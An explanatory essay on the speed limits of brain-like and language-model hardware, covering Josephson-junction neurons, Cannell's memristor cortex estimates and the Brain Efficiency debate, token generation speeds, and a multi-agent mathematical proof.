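Josephson junctions can also form neurons without optical parts, and these neurons are much faster. *Learning dynamics on the picosecond timescale in a superconducting synapse structure* (Segall, Nichols and colleagues, 2025) reports running one at up to about 13 billion spikes per second, 13 million times the maximum rate of a living neuron. It was connected to a synapse that grows stronger when two pulses arrive within 16.1 picoseconds of each other. In living synapses, the equivalent window is tens of milliseconds, about a billion times longer. Each learning event used less than an attojoule, not counting the energy used for cooling.

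The pulses were too fast to record individually, so Segall and colleagues worked out the firing rate from the average voltage and inferred the learning window by comparing measurements with simulations. The synapse's memory is also short, because a resistor drains its loop in about 8 nanoseconds.

The experiment used a single neuron, whose output split into two branches to imitate the signals on either side of a synapse. A Josephson circuit can usually drive only two others directly. To reach a thousand targets, its signal would need about ten rounds of splitting, which would take 999 splitters per neuron.

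## Jacob Cannell's 2011 memristor cortex: power, wiring and size

Cannell's 2011 sketch is specific enough to check. It describes a machine with about 100 trillion memristors, one for each synapse in a human brain, running at the speed of silicon. If its parts were as efficient as living synapses, it would need between 4 and 150 megawatts to think a million times faster than a person. At the efficiency of BrainScaleS-1, it would need about two-thirds of the world's electricity.

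### The parts list

Cannell assumed that engineers already understood the cortex's circuits and had a large research budget. Companies planned to sell memristors as a rival to flash memory, so Cannell priced them like flash, at about $2 per gigabyte and perhaps half that within a few years. At the lower price, a couple of hundred terabytes, enough for a brain, would cost around $200,000. Optical links would carry spikes between distant parts of the machine. Cannell guessed that the whole machine might use a megawatt and cost millions of dollars.

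The $200,000 pays only for storage. A flash chip reads out only a tiny part of its contents at a time, so its price doesn't include circuits that let every cell compute at once. The price also doesn't include neurons or links.

The usual way to compute with memristors is a crossbar, a grid of wires with a memristor at every crossing. Each horizontal wire carries one sending neuron's signal as a voltage Vᵢ. The memristor where it crosses vertical wire j has a conductance Gᵢⱼ, which represents the strength of the synapse from neuron i to neuron j. The currents add up on the vertical wire:

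Iⱼ = Σᵢ Gᵢⱼ Vᵢ.

Every memristor does its multiplication at the same moment, and no stored value has to move.

A crossbar needs a memristor for every possible pair of neurons, including pairs with no synapse between them. For the square-millimetre model, a single crossbar would need about six billion memristors for 0.3 billion synapses. Engineers would have to either build 20 memristors for each synapse or divide the network into many smaller crossbars, with more wiring between them.

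One reader of the sketch doubted that a memristor could replace a synapse, because a living synapse grows towards its target and where it ends up is part of what the brain computes. The spare crossings partly resolve this problem, because a learning rule could raise an unused memristor's conductance from near zero. That would have the same effect as growing a new synapse, but only between neurons that share a crossbar.

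### Why Cannell ruled out graphics cards

Graphics cards keep memory and computation separate. In the discussion of the sketch, Cannell said that a high-end card had about a billion bytes of memory and could move about 100 of them per clock cycle, a ten-millionth of the total. Matching the brain's 100 terabytes would take 100,000 cards, which together could move 10 megabytes per cycle. Cannell argued that a cortex works on nearly all of its memory in every cycle because each synapse both stores a value and computes with it.

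This comparison overstates the gap, because the card's cycle lasts a nanosecond and the neuron's about a millisecond. The card can read its whole memory 100 times per second. "Nearly all" is also too high for the cortex. A synapse receives about three spikes per second, so only about 0.3% of synapses handle one in any millisecond. A program that fetched only those synapses would read the equivalent of the whole memory about three times per biological second, so the 100,000 cards could in principle run a cortex 30 times faster than real time. Cannell estimated roughly human speed.

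A million-fold speed-up would take three million passes per second, 30,000 times as many as the cards can make. So the argument rules out a million-fold speed-up on cards that each hold a billion bytes of synapses. Newer cards have much more bandwidth but also much more memory, so the number of passes per second has stayed about the same.

Moving the data also takes energy. In *Brain Efficiency* (2022), an essay on the physical limits of brains and computers, Cannell calculated that reading a brain's worth of synapses from a card's memory, about three centimetres away, would use almost 3 kilojoules. Doing this 100 times per second would take 300 kilowatts, and doing it a million times faster would take 300 gigawatts, not counting the energy needed for arithmetic.

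Spreading one network over more machines speeds it up at first, as it did on LineShine, but communication soon becomes the limit. Cannell estimated that about 1,000 cards from 2021 could hold one brain-sized network and run 1,000 copies of it at brain speed, because a card that has fetched a synapse can use it for many copies without fetching it again. In the comments on *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell said that a million cards would give a million copies and no extra speed, which is too strong given the initial speedup.

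### Power

The square-millimetre model produces about a billion synaptic events per second. A human cortex has an area of about 200,000 square millimetres, so at a million times brain speed it would produce

10⁹ × (2 × 10⁵) × 10⁶ = 2 × 10²⁰ events per second.

Multiplying the event rate by the energy per event gives the power. BrainScaleS-1 uses about 12,000 picojoules per event (a picojoule is 10⁻¹² joules), and the brain uses 0.019 to 0.76 picojoules. *SpikeBill* (2026), a program that estimates the cost of running large spiking networks, uses an assumed value of 23 picojoules for a digital neuromorphic chip, based largely on data for Intel's first Loihi chip.

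| Energy per synaptic event | Basis | Power at a million times brain speed | Speed-up that one megawatt would allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 nanojoules | neuroAIx | 9.6 terawatts | 0.1 |
| 12 nanojoules | BrainScaleS-1 | 2.4 terawatts | 0.4 |
| 23 picojoules | *SpikeBill* | 4.6 gigawatts | 220 |
| 760 femtojoules | brain, high estimate | 150 megawatts | 6,600 |
| 19 femtojoules | brain, low estimate | 3.8 megawatts | 260,000 |
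| 5 femtojoules | needed for Cannell's megawatt | 1 megawatt | 1,000,000 |

The world generated 31,779 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to Argus Media's *Solar surge halts fossil generation rise* (2026), an average of about 3.6 terawatts. Data centres used 788 terawatt-hours, or about 90 gigawatts on average, according to Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source*. A cortex with BrainScaleS-1's efficiency would therefore use 27 times as much power as all data centres, and on one megawatt it would run slower than a living brain.

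The 4.6 gigawatts is probably too low for a complete digital machine, because it covers only synaptic events. *SpikeBill* adds 33 picojoules each time the chip updates a neuron. With 20 billion neurons and steps of 0.1 milliseconds, the updates would take another 6.7 gigawatts.

To run on a megawatt, Cannell's machine would need parts about four times as efficient as the low estimate for the brain. Other estimates of the brain's efficiency fall in the same range. *Unsupervised sleep-like intra- and inter-layer plasticity categorizes and improves energy efficiency* (2026) uses a figure of 3.09 watts for the grey matter of the human cortex, counting only energy supplied as ATP, the molecule that powers cells. A million times that is about 3 megawatts, or 15 femtojoules per event, the figure Yudkowsky used in 2008. *More than MACs* (2025) estimates that the brain performs 3.5 to 35 trillion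 synaptic operations per joule. At that efficiency, the machine would use 6 to 57 megawatts.

*More than MACs* also compares the brain with 170 AI accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of neural networks. Most are less efficient than even the lower figure for the brain, but some match it, so some chips already do simple arithmetic at roughly the brain's efficiency. However, an accelerator's operation is usually one multiplication in a large, regular batch, while a synaptic event also includes delivering a spike to one of several thousand scattered targets. Neuromorphic machines spend much of their energy on that delivery.

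If the energy per event stays the same, a subjective year of cortical activity uses the same total energy at any speed. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for that year would cost about $2 million at BrainScaleS-1's efficiency and between $3 and $130 at the brain's.

### Links between regions

Cannell estimated that spikes carry about 100 gigabits per second between regions of a human brain, through the bundles of axons called white matter. A cortex running a million times faster would need 100 petabits per second. Cannell called this requirement "staggering" but thought optical links would make it possible.

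The starting figure is reasonable if every connection has its own wire, because each spike then needs only one bit. Twenty billion neurons firing three times per second produce 60 billion spikes per second, and so 60 billion bits. On a shared link, each spike needs 35 bits to identify which of the 20 billion neurons it came from. That raises the total to about two terabits per second in a brain and two exabits (2 × 10¹⁸ bits) per second in the fast machine, about 20 times Cannell's figure.

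In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell gives 5 picojoules per bit for a leading device that converts electrical signals to light. At that rate, 100 petabits per second would use half a megawatt, and two exabits per second would use about 10 megawatts. Links between regions would therefore take at least half the power Cannell allowed for the whole machine, but would add little to a machine that used 150 megawatts.

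### Delays

A digital cortex could not run this fast on anything like today's processors, because the usual time step of 0.1 milliseconds would shrink to 0.1 nanoseconds, less than one clock cycle. *SpikeBill* puts a single neuron update at 3 nanoseconds, so even a machine with a separate core for every neuron could reach a speed-up of only about 33,000. Cannell's circuits would be analog and need no time steps, but they would still have to handle spikes that last one nanosecond instead of one millisecond.

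Distance is less of a problem. Light takes 6.7 nanoseconds to cross two metres, the width of the superconducting cube that Shainline and colleagues proposed, or about 10 nanoseconds in glass fibre. At a million-fold speed-up, those delays equal 7 to 10 milliseconds of subjective time. In a living brain, a signal takes 75 milliseconds to travel 15 centimetres along an axon at 2 metres per second, or 7.5 milliseconds at 20 metres per second. So the subjective delay across a machine two metres wide could be as short as that of most of the brain's long connections, or shorter.

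This leaves little time for anything besides travel. If converting a spike to light, routing it and converting it back took 50 nanoseconds, the spike would arrive 50 subjective milliseconds late.

### Size and heat

Cannell noted that chips with 32-nanometre features, the best available in 2010, were already about as dense as neural tissue. The smallest possible crossbar cell is a square two features wide, or 64 nanometres. A hundred trillion of them would cover 0.41 square metres, about twice the area of a human cortex and roughly that of six 30-centimetre chip wafers. If only one crossing in 20 held a synapse, they would cover about eight square metres, which would still fit in a small room.

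Heat sets a larger minimum size. Cannell puts the heat output of a 2021 graphics card at nearly a million watts per square metre of chip. At that density, a 4-megawatt cortex would need four square metres of chip and a 150-megawatt one 150 square metres. The larger machine could be stacked in 38 layers, each two metres on a side, and would fit in the cube if coolant could flow between them. At BrainScaleS-1's efficiency, the chips would cover 2.4 square kilometres. If they were laid out in a flat square, light would take five subjective seconds to cross it.

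Water could carry away even 150 megawatts of heat, at a flow of about 1.8 cubic metres per second if it warmed by 20 °C on the way through. One reader of *Brain Efficiency* calculated that water entering near freezing and leaving near boiling could remove 400 megawatts if it moved at 100 metres per second through pipes with a total cross-section of 0.01 square metres. Pumping water that fast through fine channels would take a lot of power, but a wider machine could pump it more slowly.

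### What happened to memristors

The electrical engineer Leon Chua predicted the memristor in 1971, and researchers at Hewlett-Packard announced a working one in 2008. When Cannell wrote the sketch, the company expected to sell dense, affordable memristor memory in 2013, but it never did. Hewlett-Packard later planned an experimental computer around memristors and then switched it to conventional memory in 2015.

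When a reader asked twelve years after the sketch how the prediction had turned out, Cannell replied that memristors had been "overhyped and crashed", although research continued and they might still arrive. This setback doesn't refute the rest of the design. Cannell had said in 2011 that memristors were not crucial, because the speed would come from moving the cortex's layout onto silicon. Any small device that stores a value and computes with it in the same place would do.

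The fastest candidate so far came in July 2022 from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Murat Onen and colleagues made a resistor that works by moving protons. Tom's Hardware reported in *MIT's Protonic Resistors Enable Deep Learning to Soar, In Analog* that it would make artificial synapses a million times faster. A positive voltage pushes protons through a thin layer of glass into a strip of tungsten oxide, which then conducts better. A negative voltage pulls them out again, and without a voltage they stay where they are.

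Onen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics of PSG-Based Nanosecond Protonic Programmable Resistors for Analog Deep Learning*, measured these devices while they were switching. A 5-nanosecond pulse, 200,000 times shorter than a one-millisecond spike, changed the conductance with no settling time afterwards. Each device has about 1,000 distinct conductance levels, compared with 64 on BrainScaleS-2. In a test, the devices held their values for 100 seconds, which is about three subjective years at a million-fold speed-up.

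A pulse uses roughly a femtojoule. If every synaptic event in the fast cortex also changed the synapse, the pulses would use only 0.2 megawatts in total. That figure probably leaves out the energy needed to charge the wires that deliver them. The pulses in these experiments were often 10 or 12 volts, because protons enter the oxide only under a very strong electric field. Charging a wire to 10 volts takes 400 times as much energy as charging it to 0.5 volts, which suits a transistor. Onen and colleagues think a better boundary between the glass and the oxide would lower the voltage, though the device might then hold its value for less time.

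These were measurements of single devices. One of the largest memristor chips built for neural networks, described by Weier Wan and colleagues in 2022, has about three million memristors, so a cortex with 100 trillion would need more than 30 million such chips. Companies sell resistive memory in 2026, mostly as small blocks inside other chips, but flash still dominates bulk storage, and nobody can buy 100 trillion analog memristors for $200,000 or any other price.

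### Cannell's case that the brain is near its limits

In 2011, Cannell treated the brain's slowness as a weakness that silicon would remove, but by 2022 had come to see it as a sensible way to use a small energy budget. The argument in *Brain Efficiency* starts from the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, which is about 0.02 electronvolts at room temperature (one electronvolt is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules). Cannell argues that a switch operating at this minimum would be wrong half the time, and that reliable switching takes closer to one electronvolt.

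Cannell then treats a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which uses the minimum energy to pass a bit on. This gives about 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, close to what real chips use. The same method gives about one watt for the brain's wiring. A synapse that multiplies with 8-bit precision would need about 100,000 charge carriers, which adds between 0.1 and one watt for all the brain's synapses. Cannell takes the brain's power to be 10 watts and concludes that this is within about a factor of ten of the minimum possible for its size.

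If so, power use rises in proportion to speed. A brain-like machine would use 10 watts at brain speed, 10 kilowatts at a thousand times that speed and 10 megawatts at a million times. A designer limited to 10 watts would have to choose between a large, slow memory and a small, fast one. Cannell argues the large memory is better for learning, because a person takes in about 10¹⁵ bits over a lifetime and needs room to store them.

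Cannell used this to argue against the idea that an AI could quickly redesign itself to be vastly more efficient than a brain. Yudkowsky had estimated that the brain uses about a million times the thermodynamic minimum energy, which would leave a lot of room for improvement. If Cannell is right, conventional hardware has very little room left.

### Objections about wires and heat

Checking the essay's claims takes expert knowledge of electronics, thermodynamics and neuroscience. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who was then sympathetic to Cannell's view, therefore offered a prize, hoping to start a public debate between experts (*$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, 2023). The contest drew more than 100 comments, and most of the criticism was about the wires.

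DaemonicSigil (2023), in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, pointed out that the Landauer limit applies to erasing a bit and sets no minimum energy for moving one. A hard drive drifting through space, for example, carries its data any distance without using energy. Reliability doesn't raise the minimum either, because a circuit can in principle recover most of the energy that represents a bit. On this view, the essay's estimate of about 6,000 electronvolts for an 8-bit analog multiplication is far above the minimum, since a digital multiplication could in theory use less than 0.32 electronvolts.

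Cannell replied that the essay was about conventional computers, which turn that energy into heat, and that hardly anyone is working on reversible computers, which would recover it. Cannell also agreed to say "limits for conventional computation" in future. This qualification makes the claim much weaker for what a future AI could build, but changes it little for hardware that engineers know how to make.

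Byrnes (2023), in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, argued that even ordinary wires could use far less energy. Charging a wire takes energy in proportion to the square of the voltage. Chips use about 500 millivolts because their transistors need it, but a signal of about 0.7 millivolts would be enough to stand out from the noise in the wire. The possible saving is

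(500 ÷ 0.7)² ≈ 500,000.

To get it, engineers would need billions of tiny voltage converters or a new kind of switch that responds to about a millivolt. Laboratories have demonstrated some of these ideas, but Byrnes doesn't expect them in commercial chips soon. Byrnes also rejected the model of a wire as a row of tiles. The voltage in a wire a tenth of a millimetre long rises almost simultaneously along its whole length, so there is no row of separate bits to copy.

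Another entrant tested the limit on a real coaxial cable. Over 100 metres, a one-watt signal loses 0.906 watts as heat, and the cable could in theory carry 160 gigabits per second:

0.906 watts ÷ (1.6 × 10¹¹ bits per second × 10⁵ millimetres) ≈ 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre.

Even Cannell's lowest estimate for a wire, 10 femtojoules per millimetre, is more than 150 times the cable's figure. Cannell answered that the model gives the right result if the tiles in a thick wire are made longer, because electrons travel further in it between collisions. The cable still shows that 10 femtojoules per millimetre is not a limit for wires in general, though it doesn't show how to make a low-energy connection thin enough for a chip.

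Gietelink Oldenziel, a self-described layman, announced four winners, including Byrnes and DaemonicSigil, in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023). By then, Gietelink Oldenziel had become "much more skeptical" and thought the tile model was probably invalid, but still found Cannell's points about design trade-offs important. At least two physicists had already expressed similar doubts about the brain's efficiency. Jess Riedel thought it very unlikely that the brain's computation comes anywhere near the Landauer limit, according to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020). David Wolpert expected the machinery that sends a bit along an axon to be very far from the theoretical limits, according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020).

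The other dispute was about heat. Cannell calculated that a gigahertz brain of normal size would give off a billion watts per square metre, enough to make its surface hotter than the sun's if the heat left only as radiation. Critics pointed out that brains and chips lose heat mainly to a coolant, and Cannell explained that he meant the temperature to describe a machine without cooling. A billion watts per square metre would still be about a thousand times the heat density of a graphics card. But an artificial cortex can be larger than a brain, and at a graphics card's heat density, 10 megawatts needs only 10 square metres of chip.

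Byrnes didn't think the disagreement mattered directly for AI risk. It also matters little for the million-fold figure, because the limit Cannell defended would still allow a cortex to run a million times faster on 10 megawatts. The world's data centres already use enough electricity for about 9,000 such machines. But engineers lack hardware anywhere near that efficient. At that speed, 10 megawatts allows 50 femtojoules per synaptic event, and BrainScaleS-1 uses about 240,000 times as much.

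## How fast language models think

The most capable AI systems of 2026 are language models, and most of them run on graphics cards, the hardware that Cannell ruled out for a fast cortex. A leading model writes about 15 to 225 times as fast as a person speaks, and a small model on specialised hardware writes about 5,000 times as fast. Both speeds are far below a million times, but a company can run thousands of copies at once, which on some problems makes up most of the difference.

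### Reading all at once, writing one token at a time

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An English word averages about one and a third tokens. For each token, the model passes a long list of numbers through a stack of layers, around 100 of them in a large model. Each layer multiplies the list by its weights, which are numbers set during training, and mixes in information from earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one.

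Because the training text already exists, a language model can predict each token from the real ones before it without waiting for its other predictions. Thousands of positions can therefore go through the layers together. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024 with eight billion weights, on about 15 trillion tokens. A person reading 240 words a minute would need almost 90,000 years to read that much. A training run that covered it in a month would process the text about a million times faster than a person could read it.

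A language model reads its prompt in parallel but writes its answer one token at a time, because it has to choose each token before it can start on the next. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), an NVIDIA study of the limits on inference speed, calls the reading stage "prefill" and the writing stage "decode". Decode takes most of the time in many applications.

### The memory limit

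The weights of a large model don't fit in the small, fast memory inside a graphics card's processor. For every new token, the card has to fetch them again from its main memory. This gives a simple upper limit:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token.

*Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) considers the NVIDIA A100, a card that can read 2,039 gigabytes per second. A model with seven billion weights of two bytes each is 14 gigabytes, so the card can generate at most about 145 tokens per second. Its arithmetic circuits could handle roughly 10,000, so they are idle nearly all the time. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) puts the limit at 19 tokens per second for a phone that reads 77 gigabytes per second and runs an eight-billion-weight model compressed to half a byte per weight.

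To generate a token, the hardware has to read only the weights the model uses for that token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses about 37 billion for each token, which greatly reduces the amount of data the hardware must read.

Actual speeds can be well below the limit. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) reports that an H100, a faster card than the A100, reached 27% of its peak bandwidth when writing a single stream of text. Most of the loss came from the delay in starting each small program on the card, which also slows GeNN's cortical simulations. The L4, a cheaper card with slower memory, reached 81%.

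Engineers can raise the limit by splitting the weights among many chips that read at the same time, or by keeping the weights in memory on the processor. They can also have a small model predict the next few tokens and the large model check them all in a single pass. When the predictions are right, this yields several tokens per reading of the weights.

### Current speeds

In August 2026, OpenAI began offering GPT-5.6 Sol, then its most capable public model, at up to 750 tokens per second. *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (OpenAI, 2026) describes this as up to 14 times the standard speed, which implies a standard speed of about 54 tokens per second. The service runs on hardware from Cerebras, which makes processors the size of a whole silicon wafer. In *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI*, Er (2026) explains that each wafer has 44 gigabytes of memory, so the weights can stay on the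 chips while tokens pass from one wafer to the next. Er also compares the service's speed with that of two Anthropic models, and the ratios imply about 68 tokens per second for Claude Fable 5 and 150 for Claude Opus 4.8 in its fast mode.

Graphics cards have become faster too. OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra has an Ultrafast mode that runs on ordinary NVIDIA cards at up to eight times the model's standard speed, according to Harris's *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (2026).

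Smaller models run faster still. In 2024, Cerebras ran a model with 8 billion weights at 1,800 tokens per second and one with 70 billion at 450 (Willison, 2024). By 2026, it offered Qwen 3.8 27B, a mid-sized model, at 1,500 tokens per second (SnipVote, 2026). NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPX, a rack of 256 chips based on technology from the start-up Groq, ran Gemma 4 31B at 3,431 tokens per second in an outside test (Tom's Hardware, 2026). The test sent one request at a time, which gives the highest speed per user. NVIDIA's own demonstration reached 10,996 tokens per second.

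The fastest chip is the HC1, made by the Canadian start-up Taalas. Taalas reports more than 17,000 tokens per second with Llama 3.1 8B. The Weekly Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* gives about 2,000 for the same model on Cerebras and 600 on Groq's earlier chips. Taalas builds the model's weights into the circuits, so the chip doesn't have to fetch them. But the chip can run only that model, with small adjustments at most, according to CNX Software's report on the HC1 (2026). The chip maker AMD bought Taalas in August 2026, according to Lilly's *AMD Buys Startup Taalas To Bake AI Models Straight Into Silicon* (2026).

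People speak English at about 150 words a minute, or 3.3 tokens per second, which is the basis for the last column.

| Model | Weights | Hardware | Tokens per second | Times human speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Standard | not published | not stated | about 54 | 16 |
| Claude Fable 5 | not published | not stated | about 68 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Fast | not published | not stated | about 150 | 45 |
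| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | not published | Cerebras | up to 750 | 225 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 27 billion | Cerebras | 1,500 | 450 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | Groq 3 LPX | 3,431 | 1,000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | Taalas HC1 | 17,000 | 5,100 |

Measured against silent reading at 240 words a minute, each multiple would be about 40% lower.

### Why tokens are an imperfect measure of thought

People do much of their thinking without putting it into words, as when they plan a sentence, picture a room or recognise a face. Language models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, including steps that a person would skip. A token from a large model also takes far more computation than one from a small model, so 17,000 tokens from the HC1 may contain less useful thought than 750 from GPT-5.6 Sol.

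Counting steps in series avoids some of these problems. If a neural step takes about 1.5 milliseconds, a brain can take roughly 670 in a row each second. A 100-layer model runs 5,400 layers per second when it generates 54 tokens per second, and 75,000 when it generates 750. If one layer is equivalent to one neural step, the model is 8 to 110 times faster than a person. These multiples are about half those based on speech, so the two methods give similar ranges, though nobody has shown that a layer and a neural step are equivalent.

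Counting total computation gives a very different answer. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a post written when the H100 was NVIDIA's best card, estimates that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second and that a large model needs 10¹¹ to 10¹² per token, so a brain has enough computing capacity to produce 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second. By that measure, most leading models are slower than people. But this measures the amount of work done rather than the speed of thought, since a crowd does more work than one person even if none of its members thinks faster.

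For many purposes, the most useful measure of speed is how long a whole task takes. Er reports that GPT-5.6 Sol in Ultrafast mode answered the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, in 11 hours and 11 minutes, while Claude Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes. Sol finished the exam seven times as fast, although it wrote tokens 11 times as fast.

In another Cerebras test, on professional tasks such as writing reports, Ultrafast mode finished only 5.6 times faster than the standard mode. If it wrote tokens 14 times faster, about 12% of the standard mode's time must have been spent on other things, such as running programs. In that case, even a model that wrote tokens instantly would have finished less than nine times faster.

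### Three nanoseconds per layer

A language model that wrote a million times faster than people speak would produce about 3.3 million tokens per second. Each token would take 300 nanoseconds, which leaves a 100-layer model 3 nanoseconds per layer, or about five clock cycles on an H100.

Three Groq 3 LPX racks would have enough memory bandwidth for a million-fold speed-up. Each rack can read 40 petabytes per second (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Gemma 4 31B takes up 31 gigabytes at one byte per weight, so the formula gives a limit of almost 1.3 million tokens per second per rack.

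The measured speed of 3,431 is under 0.3% of that limit. The test's long prompt adds to the reading, but not enough to explain such a large gap. Most of the remaining time must go to arithmetic, messages between chips and waiting. A message from one chip in the rack to the next takes 350 nanoseconds, which is longer than the time available for a whole token at a million-fold speed-up.

When several chips share a layer, they have to combine their partial results before the next step can begin. Davies and colleagues assume three such exchanges per layer, each taking 1.5 microseconds with more than 16 chips or 200 nanoseconds with fewer. A 100-layer model has 300 exchanges, so

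maximum speed = 1 ÷ (300 × exchange time),

or about 2,200 tokens per second with many chips and 17,000 with a few. They conclude that current kinds of hardware can pass 2,000 tokens per second for one user, but that reaching 10,000 will take smaller models, shorter texts or new algorithms.

At a million-fold speed-up, each exchange would have to finish within one nanosecond, the time light takes to travel 30 centimetres. All the hardware for a layer would therefore have to fit in a very small space, and there would be no time left for arithmetic.

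Putting the whole model on one chip removes the messages between chips, but it is still too slow to reach a million times the speed of human speech. The HC1, which runs Llama 3.1 8B this way, takes 59 microseconds per token, or 1.8 microseconds for each of the model's 32 layers. It would have to be about 200 times faster.

### A circuit for every weight

*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* is an argument against comparing a billion clock ticks per second with a neuron's firing rate. An A100's clock ticks every 0.7 nanoseconds, but fetching data from the nearest cache takes about 30 ticks, and from the next one 200 to 350. With the other delays, even the smallest matrix multiplication (the main operation in a layer) takes about 4.5 microseconds. One large enough to use the card efficiently takes about 100 microseconds. A 100-layer model needs at least 200 of them in a row:

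200 × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens per second.

The post calls this "not too far from human reading speed", though it is about nine times as fast as a person reads. It also gives the 50 tokens per second as the reason nobody had offered much faster service, which is out of date. The 100 microseconds was the time needed to use a card efficiently, and a company willing to leave circuits idle can go faster. With the post's own minimum of 4.5 microseconds, the same model would write about 1,100 tokens per second. The main point still holds, since even the HC1 takes tens of thousands of clock ticks per token if its clock runs at about a gigahertz.

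One reader, an engineer who worked on AI chips, replied that a brain is fast despite its slow parts because it has separate hardware for every connection. A chip could do the same, with its own multiplier for each weight. The engineer calculated from the H100's advertised arithmetic speed and clock rate that it has 563,818 multipliers. GPT-3.5, which the engineer assumed had 175 billion weights, would need 310,384 times as much silicon as an H100. The advertised speed assumes that the card can skip half of the weights, so the multiple should be about twice as large. The engineer estimated that this machine would run one to two million times faster than a brain.

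A critic pointed out that signals would need time to cross the machine. A single chip with 10¹⁵ multipliers, enough for a much larger model, would cover about two square kilometres, and light could cross it only about 300,000 times per second. The layers also have to run in order, so the machine can't do all its multiplications in one clock cycle. The engineer answered that the machine would use many chips instead of one, with a separate group for each layer and optical fibre carrying results between groups. At ten clock cycles per layer, a 187-layer network would need a clock speed of 6.25 to 10 gigahertz to run a million times faster than the human visual system.

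By that reckoning, the H100's actual clock of 1.755 gigahertz would give a speed-up of at most 280,000. Ten ticks is also optimistic. GPT-3, whose design is public, adds up about 12,000 products for each output of a typical matrix multiplication. Circuits that add these in pairs, then add the sums in pairs until one number is left, need 14 rounds. Each of GPT-3's 96 layers does at least four such multiplications in a row. At one tick per round, a layer would take about 60 ticks and a token about 3.3 microseconds, even if signals travelled instantly. The machine would write about 300,000 tokens per second, some 90,000 times as fast as a person speaks.

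The HC1 is the closest thing to a test of the idea. Giving each of its eight billion weights its own H100-style multiplier would have taken about 14,000 times the silicon of an H100. Taalas fitted the model onto a single chip about the size of an H100, so the engineer greatly overestimated the silicon a hardwired model needs. But the HC1 shares its circuits much more than the engineer's design would, and it is correspondingly slower.

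The engineer also saw no use for the speed, because models of the time went wrong or got stuck within a few minutes. Models can now work for days, so extra speed is much more valuable.

### One fast model or thousands of slower ones

Serving many users together, which engineers call batching, requires little extra reading from memory because the chip uses each weight it fetches for all of them, as with the copies of a cortex in Cannell's estimate. Batching slows each user's answer but greatly increases total output.

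Davies and colleagues calculate two extremes for 128 chips running Llama 3 405B, a model with 405 billion weights. With short texts, the chips could write a single answer at 776 tokens per second, or about 12,000 answers at once at 28 tokens per second each, for a total of 337,000 tokens per second. The single copy would think 230 times as fast as a person speaks. Each of the 12,000 copies would think eight times as fast as speech, but together they would produce more than 400 times as much text as the single copy.

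Long texts make batching less effective because the machine has to store separate data about the text so far in each conversation, and it can't share that data between conversations. With 128,000 tokens in each conversation, the same machine could serve only about 380 users at 42 tokens per second each. Their combined speed would be about 22 times what a single user could get.

Hardware tests also favor volume. *AMD MI455X Beats Nvidia on LLM Tokens per Dollar* (Hart, 2026) reports AMD's figure of 21,333 tokens per second from one card running DeepSeek-R1, in a test with no limit on how long each answer takes. That is enough for about 400 copies of the model, each running at GPT-5.6 Sol's standard speed.

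Moderate speed-ups are cheap. OpenAI's *Fast mode* lists GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 2.5 times the standard speed for twice the price. The cost rises steeply only near the top speed, where most of the hardware serves a single user.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics about the equations that describe how fluids move. The proof shows that a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point where the speed becomes infinite. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the question as unresolved for about 90 years. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that 10,000 copies of an unreleased AI model found the singularity, working as agents without step-by-step human direction.

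They took about 88 hours, according to an OpenAI account that Willison quotes. They sent one another 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. GPT-6 Astra then spent another 17 hours turning the proof into a form that a computer could check. If all 10,000 agents worked the whole time, they put in

10,000 × 88 hours = 880,000 hours, or about 100 years.

Each agent averaged 41 tokens per second, only 12 times as fast as a person speaks. Together they wrote 410,000 tokens per second, equal to the output of 123,000 people talking at once. OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars" (Axios, *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, 2026). At GPT-5.6 Sol's standard price of $20 per million output tokens, 130 billion tokens would cost $2.6 million.

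A single mind that wrote a million times faster than people speak would have needed about 11 hours to produce the same 130 billion tokens. The agents took eight times as long on existing hardware. So on a problem that divides this well, a large group of ordinary models can come within a factor of ten of such a mind's speed.

The average agent wrote 13 million tokens in the 88 hours, which would take a person 45 days of non-stop talking. A line of reasoning passed from agent to agent can't have been much longer than that, unless some agents wrote far faster than the average. The proof therefore needed a lot of work but no extremely long chain of thought. The agents also had some advantage because OpenAI began the project after hearing rumours that two of the prize problems had been solved, and it's easier to keep trying when you know a problem is solvable.

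A group of agents can work well on mathematics because they can try many approaches at once and check one another's steps. Searching for flaws in software also divides well, both for this reason and because success is easy to recognise. Other work has to be done in order. For example, cryptographers make "time-lock puzzles" that require squaring a number billions of times, with each result going into the next step, so a second computer doesn't help. Learning a new subject, or designing a system whose later parts depend on earlier choices, falls in between.

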